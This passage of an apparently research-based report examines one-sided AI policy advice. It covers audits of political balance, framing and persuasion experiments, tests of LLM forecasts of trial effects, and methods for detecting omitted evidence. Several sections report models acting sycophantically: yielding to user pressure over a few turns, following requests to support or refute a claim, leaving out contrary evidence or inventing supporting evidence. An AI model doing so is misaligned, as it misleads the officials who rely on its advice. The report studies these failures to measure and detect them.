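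Thirty words is enough to give both sides. "Tennessee's trial raised scores, but California's statewide programme had unclear results and ran short of qualified teachers and classrooms" takes 19, and Gemini gave both sides almost every time under the same limit. A tight limit evidently exposes a tendency in some models to give only the argument they rank strongest when space is short. Officials who ask for a two-line briefing may therefore get one-sided answers more often than the replication's longer answers suggest.

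More surprisingly, removing the other instructions changed the political balance of GPT-5.5's answers more than removing the word limit did. When the replicator tested these instructions separately, the sentence about the title appeared to matter more than the one about reading level, although the difference was within the margin of error. The replicator guesses that the word "essay" leads models to argue for a position, as essays often do.

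The last step in the table changes the questions instead of the instructions. The replicator kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions remained. If so, GPT-5.5 had given only left-leaning arguments in about 65% of its answers to the 11 removed questions, and Claude in about 25%.

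A one-sided answer may be better on some questions, such as those about conquest. Gemini was the only model in the *Post*'s test to offer an argument for conquest, that it could strengthen the American economy. Including the argument helped Gemini's balance score, but few readers would think it improved the answer. The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The same problem would arise in policy advice if an auditor required an argument for a programme that every good trial had found useless.

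### Both sides, one recommendation

A model could mention arguments from both sides in every answer and still always recommend the same side. Its answers would count as balanced under both the *Post*'s measure and *DeepTRACE*'s. This is the most serious objection to taking 15.8% and 0% as the true extent of the problem.

The replicator had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again on stricter criteria. On the mainstream questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left-leaning side at least somewhat, but only 21.1% failed to give the right-leaning arguments real consideration. Of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, 29.5% favoured the left-leaning side, and all of those gave the right-leaning arguments real consideration. In a third scoring, based on the quality of evidence, the framing and the final recommendation, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre,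 most of them moderately, compared with 15.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

So GPT-5.5 usually mentioned both sides and usually favoured one. A preference is not necessarily a bias, since on some questions the evidence is stronger on the left and a useful adviser has to say which option looks better. But counting sides and judging recommendations can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answers. The judges are also language models, and for each model tested, one judge comes from the company that made it. Human ratings show a similar pattern, at least for older systems. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study of 180,000 assessments from about 10,000 Americans, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived left-leaning bias in models' answers.

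Balance can also disappear during a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) gives an example in which a user supports decriminalising abortion and asks for the model's view. The model first replies that there are substantial arguments on several sides, but by the fourth turn, after continued pressure from the user, it answers that the evidence favours decriminalisation. This single example doesn't show how often models give way. However, the audits above scored replies to single questions, so they would have recorded only the balanced answer. They don't test the longer exchanges an official might have with a chatbot while working through a draft.

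Political lean, left or right, is only a rough guide to selective precedent. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), University of Michigan researcher Ceren Budak notes that companies' decisions can introduce biases that go beyond party politics.

### How far an answer follows the question

Experiments that hold the facts fixed and change only the wording show how much the phrasing of a question affects the answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, built 54,756 questions from 756 cases and instructions in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must classify the legal issue. The right answer is "courts", and one of the wrong options is "consumer". The neutral version asks which category fits, while loaded versions name one category, such as "courts" or "consumer",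 and ask whether it fits.

On neutral multiple-choice questions, the nine models got 55% to 62% right. They got 70% to 90% right when the wording favoured the correct option and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. The 48% to 62% range understates the effect of naming a wrong answer, because it includes questions where only an attached reason pointed the wrong way. The models scored 67% to 85% on those. This table covers the simplest questions, which name an option and give no reason.

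| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

The small models mostly agreed with whatever the question named. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama rarely did, which suggests that the problem is smaller in larger models. Kim and colleagues tested only open models, made them answer in a few words without reasoning first, and included no policy questions. The table is therefore stronger evidence that wording can dominate an answer than that it does so in current commercial chatbots.

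An official's stated opinion may affect a model's answer less than a request for evidence on one side. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity, and ran each prompt ten times per model. Every prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes/no question. Half also asked the model to focus on evidence that supported the belief, or on evidence that challenged it. The other half had no such instruction and asked about either the belief or its opposite. Because the prompts come in opposing pairs, a model that ignored the user would match the requested or stated direction 50% of the time.

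| Model | Followed a request to support or challenge | Agreed with a stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

The request had a large effect on the models' answers, and the belief had a small one. When asked to challenge the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, some models answered "no" and cited the geometry of curved surfaces as justification. Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference.

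The second column slightly understates agreement because its total includes answers that were neither yes nor no. Of Gemini's definite answers, 54% agreed with the user. Adas and colleagues call Claude's agreement significant in their discussion, but the p-value in their table is 0.211, which is no evidence of an effect. Opinions can still do harm, since a wrong answer presented as the user's view lowered accuracy in Avena and colleagues' probability puzzles, which were harder than most of the problems here.

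This helps explain the high rates in *DeepTRACE*. "Why should we ban bottled water?" is much closer to a request for supporting evidence than to a passing remark about the user's opinion, and models follow that kind of request most. Adas and colleagues required yes-or-no answers, so they could not measure how many arguments an answer left out. But they noticed that on topics such as abortion, the models' brief explanations often used the arguments for the chosen answer and ignored the rest.

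### False assumptions and missing evidence

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, come closer to measuring omission. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions with five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral inquiry to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Averaged over the five strengths, the share of false claims that models that reason before answering failed to challenge ranged from 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (a small open OpenAI model). For the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%.

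The researchers also read 240 answers in which two open models had supported a false claim, along with the models' reasoning. In 43% of these answers, the models had presented supportive information selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Invented evidence was less common, appearing in about 12%, nearly all of them responses to the two strongest wordings, which asked for a piece of writing. Both percentages are shares of failures, not of all answers, and cover only these two models.

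The models did worst on claims rated as partly true. The correct response to these was neutral, but the reasoning models gave one only 4% to 18% of the time. In most cases they did worse than the same models without reasoning, because reasoning made them more decisive. Much policy evidence is similarly mixed, including California's on class sizes, and a model that turns it into a firm yes or no has to leave some of it out.

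### The model's share and the test's share

Removing the *Post*'s instructions cut GPT-5.5's left-only share on the same 30 questions by more than half, from 80% to 34%. Dropping the fringe questions as well lowered it to 15.8%, so about four fifths of the original figure depended on the instructions and those questions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the entire figure did. How much each change contributed is uncertain, because the replicator made them in a fixed order and a different order might have divided the total differently.

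The test overstated how often GPT-5.5 left out a side, but it did not produce those four fifths by itself. Gemini received the same instructions and questions and scored 7%. One-sidedness on this scale required both a restrictive prompt and a model that dropped a side in response. The replication also found a leftward preference in most of GPT-5.5's answers to mainstream questions. The *Post*'s measure could not detect this preference when an answer presented both sides.

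The *DeepTRACE* results can't be divided this way because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not ask neutral versions of their questions. The bottled-water example and the experiments on wording suggest that neutral versions would have produced much lower rates, especially for GPT-5 deep research, whose long reports had plenty of room to present a second side. The tools answered identical questions, so the 40-point spread between them must come from the tools themselves, though some of it reflects how much relevant material each one wrote.

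Loaded questions are a flaw in a test of a model's own leanings, but people also ask them in practice. An official who has decided on smaller classes is likely to ask for the evidence that they work, and 54.7% may then be a better guide than 15.8% to what a research tool will leave out. The replication's figures are the better guide for a plainly worded question on a mainstream dispute, with no limit on length. In the replication, the chance of omitting the right-leaning side entirely was about one in six with GPT-5.5 and close to zero with Claude Opus 4.8.

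## Tests of whether models can forecast a policy's effect

A model might recommend small classes based on Tennessee's results alone for two reasons. It may predict that the policy will work almost anywhere because it has learned too little about when such policies fail. Or it may predict a realistic effect, such as a small and uncertain gain, but leave it out of its answer. More knowledge would help mainly in the first case. Researchers can help separate the two cases by asking the model for a numerical forecast and comparing it with a trial's later results.

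*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the most relevant test of this kind. Six models forecast the results of economics studies that became public only after the models' training data ended.

### From trial registrations to questions

Economists often record a trial's treatment, participants and planned outcome measures in a public registry before they know the results. Vivalt searched two registries for studies whose first public results appeared in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 papers had detailed enough registrations and no earlier disclosure of their findings. They covered subjects such as AI tutoring, help for jobseekers, and savings and health in Kenya.

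Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the registrations without seeing the results, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. The models produced 14,103 questions, but most had no single matching number in the finished papers. Vivalt kept only those with a closely matching result that could be converted to standard deviations, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

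Each model received the study's protocol and worked without web access. It answered questions only from papers released after its knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data ends. GPT-6 Astra's cut-off is 30 April 2026, so it answered 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onward.

### A worked forecast

In an invented example of the scoring, a district plans a trial of small classes. Scores on its reading test have a standard deviation of 40 points. Given the trial's protocol, a model forecasts a gain of 10 points, with an 80% chance that the reported gain will be between 2 and 18. The trial finds a gain of 8.

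In standard deviations, the forecast is 10/40 = 0.25 and the result is 8/40 = 0.20. The error is 0.05 SD and the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. Someone who always predicted zero would have missed by 0.20 SD, for a squared error of 0.04. The result also falls inside the model's range, so the range counts as a success.

The mean squared error averages these squares, first within each paper and then across papers. Because the misses are squared, one miss of 0.5 SD adds as much as a hundred misses of 0.05 SD. The table gives the results for the 21 newest papers. Its last column covers the 19 papers with usable standard errors and subtracts the part of the error that comes from chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict.

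| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero and 39% lower than if it had predicted the other papers' average. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 for the other papers' average. An error of 0.053 would hardly matter for an effect as large as Tennessee's in reading, which was several times that size. For a programme with a true effect of 0.05, it could make the programme look useless or twice as effective as it is. Astra also made some much larger errors, and a few papers account for most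 of the squared error.

Another benchmark more closely resembles the use of precedents. Vivalt's earlier collection of impact evaluations has 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, with at least three papers each. Predicting each study from all the others gave a mean squared error of 0.095. Effects in that collection were larger than in the newest papers, and rescaling them to the same size lowers the error to 0.035. Astra's error of 0.021 is still lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.116), and the two sets of studies cover different programmes. Even so, it is hard to argue that Astra's forecasts from a protocol are much worse than those of an adviser who has averaged every comparable precedent.

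### How reliable the ranges are

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of results fall inside its 80% ranges. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results did, close enough to 80% that the differences could be chance. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3% of results. The models also tended to give wider ranges for the effects they forecast less accurately, so a wide range was a useful warning. By contrast, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found in *Forecasting Social Science* that people who were more confident in their forecasts of experiments were less accurate.

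Models' ranges are much less reliable for other kinds of numbers. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions based on news reports, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. Even with a tool for searching older articles, no model's 90% ranges contained the answer 90% of the time, though Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models for population statistics, such as how common a disease is, and found that their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

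The subject matter probably explains some of this contrast. Treatment effects mostly fall in a fairly narrow range around zero, while the answers to the news questions ran from fractions to numbers above 100,000. Coverage was worst for the largest numbers. Vivalt's prompts also told the models to allow for uncertainty about the effect and sampling noise. An official who asks a model how much a policy will raise test scores and how many extra teachers it will need should therefore not trust the two ranges equally.

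Astra's forecasts were at least stable, changing by an average of 0.011 SD when Vivalt repeated identical requests. Claude's budgets for Germany had varied far more across identical requests.

### What the models were given

Astra had a protocol for the trial it was forecasting. A protocol can specify who will take part, what the treatment involves, what the comparison group will receive and when researchers will measure the outcome. An answer with missing context leaves out these conditions. An official who types "Will smaller classes raise test scores here?" supplies almost none of them.

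Models tended to forecast studies with longer protocols more accurately, even after Vivalt controlled for the type of registration. This does not prove that a longer question would get a better answer, because the relationship varied between models and registries, and well-documented trials may be easier to predict. In EconCausal, tripling the limit on summaries to 300 words barely helped, which gives some reason for doubt, but many trial plans are far longer than that.

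Vivalt also changed the instructions while keeping the protocol the same, asking the models either to consider the relevant literature in a structured way or to think through several scenarios. Neither change made forecasts systematically more accurate.

Some protocols contained unusually helpful information. Three papers supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions, and all three protocols reported findings from pilot studies. The protocol for a study of nursing home admissions, for example, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes had responded during the pilot. But the pilots do not explain the overall result, because without those three papers Astra's mean squared error was still lower than that of always predicting zero (0.023 compared with 0.044).

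### Policies outside the sample

Of the original 39 papers, 37 used randomised designs. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. Many of the trials tested something small and well defined, such as a message, a payment or a piece of software. California's statewide cut in class sizes was not registered as a trial, and to forecast its effect, a model would have had to foresee the shortage of teachers. Astra's accuracy on trials is weak evidence that it could have foreseen that shortage.

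Few effects in the sample were harmful, and the models forecast few harmful ones. A forecaster that never predicted harm would therefore lose little accuracy in this test, so the test is a poor guide to whether models can anticipate the most serious counterexamples. The questions also cover only outcomes reported in the finished papers, so the models were not tested on any disappointing outcomes that researchers may have dropped.

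The training data might also have included some results. Vivalt excluded any paper whose findings might have appeared earlier, including in a seminar abstract, conference slides or a news story, and asked the models to report any memorized results. The models recalled results from some of the excluded papers but none from the 39 in the sample. Vivalt then removed each model's most accurately forecast papers, up to about half the sample, and the remaining forecasts still beat the average of the other papers. These checks don't completely rule out that results leaked into the training data.

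The four papers released in January offer another check. Vivalt's averages imply that always predicting zero has a mean squared error of about 0.34 on these four, so some of their effects must have been very large. GPT-5.5's error was only about 0.03, and GPT-5.1's was 0.04. GPT-5.1's knowledge ends in September 2024, so it is unlikely to have read results first published in 2026. It probably inferred from the protocols that the effects would be large.

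### Models that play the participants

A model can also forecast an effect by simulating the people in an experiment. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition of 70 survey experiments. Their forecast of a treatment's effect was the difference between the average simulated answers with and without it. Across 469 effects, these forecasts correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

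GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of effects. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that human forecasters also overestimate effects on average. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was still more accurate than using either alone.

A high correlation can hide overestimated effects. If every forecast were double the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect. GPT-4 could therefore help an official choose the better of two messages but badly mislead one deciding whether either was worth the money.

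Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed 156 comparisons from the same archive that the original researchers had made hypotheses about. GPT-4's raw forecasts correlated at 0.81 with the results, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. Rescaling each study's forecasts, using the relationship between forecasts and results in the other studies, raised the improvement to 66%. This suggests that GPT-4 had learned a good deal about which treatments work better than others, even though its raw forecasts were badly scaled.

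Halving every forecast would not safely correct other models, because a model can also underestimate an effect. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment that told Americans that 79% of their fellow Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The message moved real participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.351 SD, but moved simulated participants' beliefs by 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much.

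### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often judge a simulation by whether its answers resemble those of real people, which can be misleading because a treatment effect is a difference between two sets of answers. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 63 with it. A simulation that gives 61 both times is never off by more than two points, but it misses the whole effect. If it gave 40 and 43 instead, it would get the three-point effect right despite being off by 20 points both times.

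Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how accurately the same simulations predicted individual answers and treatment effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. Three small LLMs simulated each participant from a profile. Their errors on individual answers averaged 24.3 to 26.1 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23.0 to 23.7 points of two conventional regression models. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

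Across countries, errors on individual answers were almost unrelated to errors in treatment effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10. When the researchers showed the models real answers from similar people, the errors on individual answers fell, but the errors in treatment effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's forecasts of how much people would do for the environment, the error in the treatment effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

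One reason was that the models tied behaviour too closely to opinion. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among GPT-4o mini's simulated ones. A policymaker who tested a message on such a simulation could mistake a change in opinion for a change in behaviour.

Li and Ji studied only climate attitudes and behaviour, and their three models were small and are now old. Their results do not contradict Vivalt's, because Vivalt asked models to predict the effect itself and scored the predictions against a trial. Li and Ji's results do show that convincing simulated citizens are no substitute for checking predictions against a trial.

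### Why good forecasts can miss null results

Vivalt's results seem hard to square with EconCausal, in which models recognised only 19% of null results. Newer models are part of the explanation but cannot be all of it, because Claude Opus 4.6 took both tests. (The 19% is an average over 19 models, so Opus 4.6 may have done better.)

The same accurate estimates can score poorly in EconCausal, which requires a label for each policy, and well in Vivalt's test, which requires the size of the effect. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 policies apart but correctly estimates that 55 will produce significant increases, 25 no significant effect and 20 something else. If it must choose one label for each policy, its best answer is always "increase", and it identifies none of the null results. If it must forecast a size, it could predict a small gain for all 100 and be only slightly wrong about the null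 results.

Whether a result is null also depends on how precisely the study measures the effect. If a policy truly raises scores by 0.04 SD, a study with a standard error of 0.03 will find a significant increase only about a quarter of the time, because the estimate has to reach about 0.06. The most likely label is therefore "none". With a standard error of 0.01, the threshold drops to about 0.02, and the estimate will show a significant increase 98% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect would need to know the size of the study to predict the label. A trial protocol often gives the planned sample size, but EconCausal's summaries, which are at most 100 words, may leave it out.

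Simulated participants are particularly bad at reproducing null results. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used three older models to simulate participants in 156 psychology and management experiments. The simulations found a significant effect 68% to 83% of the time when the human studies had found none. Simulated participants answer too uniformly, so even a trivial difference between groups can pass a significance test.

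GPT-4's forecasts in the Ashokkumar archive had a similar weakness. Of the 156 human comparisons, 93 were not significant, so always predicting "not significant" would have been right 93 times. GPT-4 was right 91 or 110 times, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in its forecasts. The same forecasts correlated at 0.81 with the real effects.

The size of an effect is usually more useful to an official than its label, since even a reliable gain of 0.01 SD may not justify the cost of thousands of extra teachers. A model that forecasts sizes well could therefore give good advice even if it predicts null results poorly, as long as it includes both the size and the uncertainty in its answer.

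For programmes like those in Vivalt's sample, a one-sided answer from a recent model is therefore more likely to reflect how the model uses its information than a lack of it. Asking for a numerical forecast might bring out more of that information, but Vivalt did not ask the models for written advice on the same programmes. A direct test would give a model a protocol and ask for a forecast, then ask in a fresh conversation, phrased as an official would put it, whether the programme will work. If the forecast were a gain of 0.03 SD and the written answer described only the programme's greatest successes, the answer would have left out information that the model could use in a forecast.

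## How one-sided answers are detected

To score a written answer, someone must decide what it claims, which side each claim favours and which cases it should have mentioned. The same answer can pass or fail depending on these decisions. By contrast, a forecast of a trial's result is easy to score once the trial has ended, because both are numbers.

There is no standard test for selective precedent, but existing methods can be combined into a workable one:

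1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Mark each claim as favourable to the policy, unfavourable or neutral.
3. Compare the cases in the answer with a reference list of known studies, drawn up before anyone reads the answer.
4. Check whether the answer names the conditions on which the successes depended.

### An invented example

Suppose ten trials have tested after-school tutoring. Test scores rose in trials A, B and C, showed no detectable change in five, and fell in two. The first three trials used qualified teachers, while the other seven used volunteers. An official asks a chatbot whether tutoring works, and it replies: "After-school tutoring raises test scores. Trials A, B and C all found clear gains, though critics disagree."

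The reply makes five claims. The opening statement and the three trial results are favourable, and the remark about critics is unfavourable.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one claim on each side | Yes |
| Favourable trials reported | 3 of 3 |
| Unfavourable trials reported | 0 of 7 |
| Need for qualified teachers mentioned | No |

A yes/no test of whether an answer includes both sides, like the one in *DeepTRACE*, would pass this reply because it has two words about critics. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes the same imbalance in news articles, where one side gets named sources and the other gets a single vague sentence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also lists "critics say" as a form of bias, but one that favours the critics because nobody has to defend the opinion. In this reply, the phrase works against the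 critics because an official cannot look up an objection with no source.

Lack of space is a poor excuse for the omission, because "Three of ten trials found gains, five found no effect and two found harm" covers all seven unfavourable results in 14 words. The check should therefore count the results reported, not the trials named. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a random choice of three trials from the ten would give the three that found gains only once in 120 times. One reply cannot show a general tendency, so an auditor would need to repeat the test on many policies.

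### Why the reference list matters

In medicine, the studies a chatbot cites can be checked against the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that searches for every relevant study on a treatment. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared 720 chatbot responses with the studies in such reviews. On average, a response cited 39.2% of the studies that the reviewers had included and 5.0% of those they had excluded. Repeated requests also produced different lists. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average overlap between two responses was 0.56, where 1 means identical sets of included studies.

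To detect selective precedent, an auditor has to calculate what percentage of the favourable studies and what percentage of the unfavourable studies the answer cites, as in the tutoring example. An answer that cites 39% of all the studies could still have chosen them fairly.

Evidence from medical notes suggests that asking an LLM judge what an answer has left out, without giving it a list, is quicker but works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes of medical consultations with copies in which one fact had been removed, added or altered. Judges with access to the full transcript scored both versions. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

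Fox and colleagues think the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Rewording the question and taking repeated votes did not solve the problem. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. The task is easier for a judge given a list of ten trials, because it does not have to work out the list itself, but harder for a judge with no list, because the judges in the experiment had the transcript to work from.

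People would still have to agree on which cases belong on the list, and the medical study suggests this could be difficult. Two models that graded the importance of the same details agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.18). Another pair, which had a written grading guide, reached 0.66. A guide for policy cases would need to define how similar a programme must be to count as comparable, and whether a trial too small to detect a realistic effect counts as a failure.

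### Correcting for what a research tool has read

A developer can also compare the documents a research tool read with all those it could have read. In the tutoring example, if each trial scores 1 for gains, 0 for a null result and −1 for harm, the ten trials average 0.1. If a tool opened only the reports on A, B and C, the average for the trials it covered would be 1.

Xiao and colleagues' proposed correction estimates the average score for the whole collection when the tool has read only some of the documents. It predicts a score for every document, including the unread ones, then adjusts the average according to how wrong the predictions were for the documents the tool read. Among those, documents the tool was unlikely to choose get more weight because they represent similar documents it skipped.

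In the test on 36 disputed claims, the correction reduced the average error by 60.1% compared with averaging the documents read. On 200 medical questions, the reduction was only 9.2%. The method also needs a fixed collection of documents and a record of how likely the tool was to pick each one. A developer could keep such records, but an outsider auditing a commercial chatbot would not have them.

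### ConflictScore

The documents a chatbot retrieves often disagree. Ordinary fact-checking software can miss this because it may accept a claim as soon as one document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead splits an answer into claims and has a language model compare each claim with one document at a time and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

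If *s* documents support a claim and *c* contradict it, the two versions of the score are

count score = share of claims for which *s* and *c* are both above zero

ratio score = average of *c*/(*s* + *c*) over all claims.

Lower scores are better. Suppose the chatbot had the reports of all ten tutoring trials. Three support "After-school tutoring raises test scores". The other seven contradict it if the labelling model treats a null result as a contradiction, which gives a ratio of 0.7. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so all ten reports support the 14-word sentence about gains, null results and harm. That sentence scores 0, so an answer gets a better score for including the disagreement.

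The method can also miss one-sided answers that describe trials individually. No report contradicts "Trial A found clear gains", since the other nine are about different trials. If the labelling model finds no conflict in the last four claims of the chatbot's reply, the reply has a count score of 0.20 and a ratio score of 0.14. Without its opening sentence, it would score a perfect 0 on both while still reporting none of the seven unfavourable trials. Liu and colleagues suspect that the opposite error affects some of their results, with a balanced report scoring worse each time it attributes a finding to one source. In both cases, the score depends heavily on how the software divides the text into claims.

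Liu and colleagues checked the labelling step on 2,293 claims that came with an answer key. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90.1% of the conflicts, and 98.0% of those it flagged were real. But most of the conflicts came from doctored documents or from different things with the same name, such as two towns called Cleveland. On 434 claims about real controversies, it found 93.5% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged about 16% of the claims without one. The researchers examined 50 apparent errors by hand and found that the answer key was wrong in 28 of them.

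Three small models wrote reports on 100 topics from conflicting web pages. For between 51% and 54% of the claims in these reports, some documents supported the claim and others contradicted it. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts changed that share by less than two percentage points, and in one case made it worse.

Feeding the detected conflicts back to a model was more useful. Four models answered two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then revised their answers after seeing which of their claims had conflicting evidence. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 1.0 to 2.4 points for the other three. Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Because the method counts documents, it cannot detect when most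 of them are wrong. In one case, a model switched from a right answer to saying that chewing gum is illegal in Singapore because several documents said so, when only importing and selling it are illegal.

In the experiment, the models never revised their answers without the conflict report, so the second attempt itself may account for some of the gain. A similar test by Singha Roy and colleagues suggests that a second attempt alone does little. When GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 revised research reports with no new information, their scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points. When they received the supporting and limiting evidence that the researchers' software had extracted from the cited documents, their scores rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, although these revisions were also longer.

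Singha Roy and colleagues also point out that a claim can leave out something important even when every cited document supports it. The reports on trials A, B and C all support the claim that tutoring raises scores, and all three would mention qualified teachers, which the claim leaves out. ConflictScore would find no conflict among them. A search for limiting conditions, such as the one these researchers use, could catch the omission, but how serious it is remains a matter of judgement. In the study, two people who rated the same conclusions gave identical scores only 58% of the time.

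### Judges that choose a side

LLM judges can be one-sided too. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), judges received factual claims with evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The dataset labelled 150 of the claims "conflicting", a category that also covers cherry-picked claims. The table gives the share of these 150 claims that each judge called supported or refuted instead.

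| Judge | With detailed instructions | With brief definitions only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

The detailed instructions defined when to answer "conflicting", included a rule against reducing a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three examples in which "conflicting" was correct. The judges still chose a side on a fifth to a half of the claims. They also chose a side on 9% to 29% of a smaller set where the right answer was "insufficient".

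At least two of the judges could often identify the conflict in the evidence. In a separate conversation, Xu asked the judges whether the same evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The check was too unreliable with the other two judges to draw conclusions about them.

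Some remedies did little. A panel of three older models, deciding by majority, chose a side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims, and in almost half of these cases two judges outvoted a third that had declined to choose. The judges' stated confidence did little to distinguish these errors from correct verdicts, averaging 0.90 for the errors and 0.93 for the correct verdicts. Having GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence on each side before deciding cut its rate of such errors from 29% to 18%, but it also began to label claims as conflicting when they were not. The change prevented 17 errors and caused 11 new ones.

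The percentages in the table are rough because the labels are open to dispute. For example, the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, in healthy people, but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes", which counts as an error, though many careful readers would give the same answer. When two people applied written rules to 20 claims, one classed three as conflicting and the other classed two entirely different claims as conflicting.

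Xu tested fact-checking, not the scoring of policy advice, but the same risk applies to both. A judge that interprets mixed evidence on tutoring as showing that it works could mark down an answer for correctly calling the evidence mixed. It seems safer to ask a judge only narrow questions, such as whether the answer reports the result of trial D, and to calculate coverage from its replies. A person can check each of those replies much more easily than an overall verdict on fairness.

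### Approval from opposing sides

Another approach is to ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first rules out any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing any from the other. It then defines the neutral answer as the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

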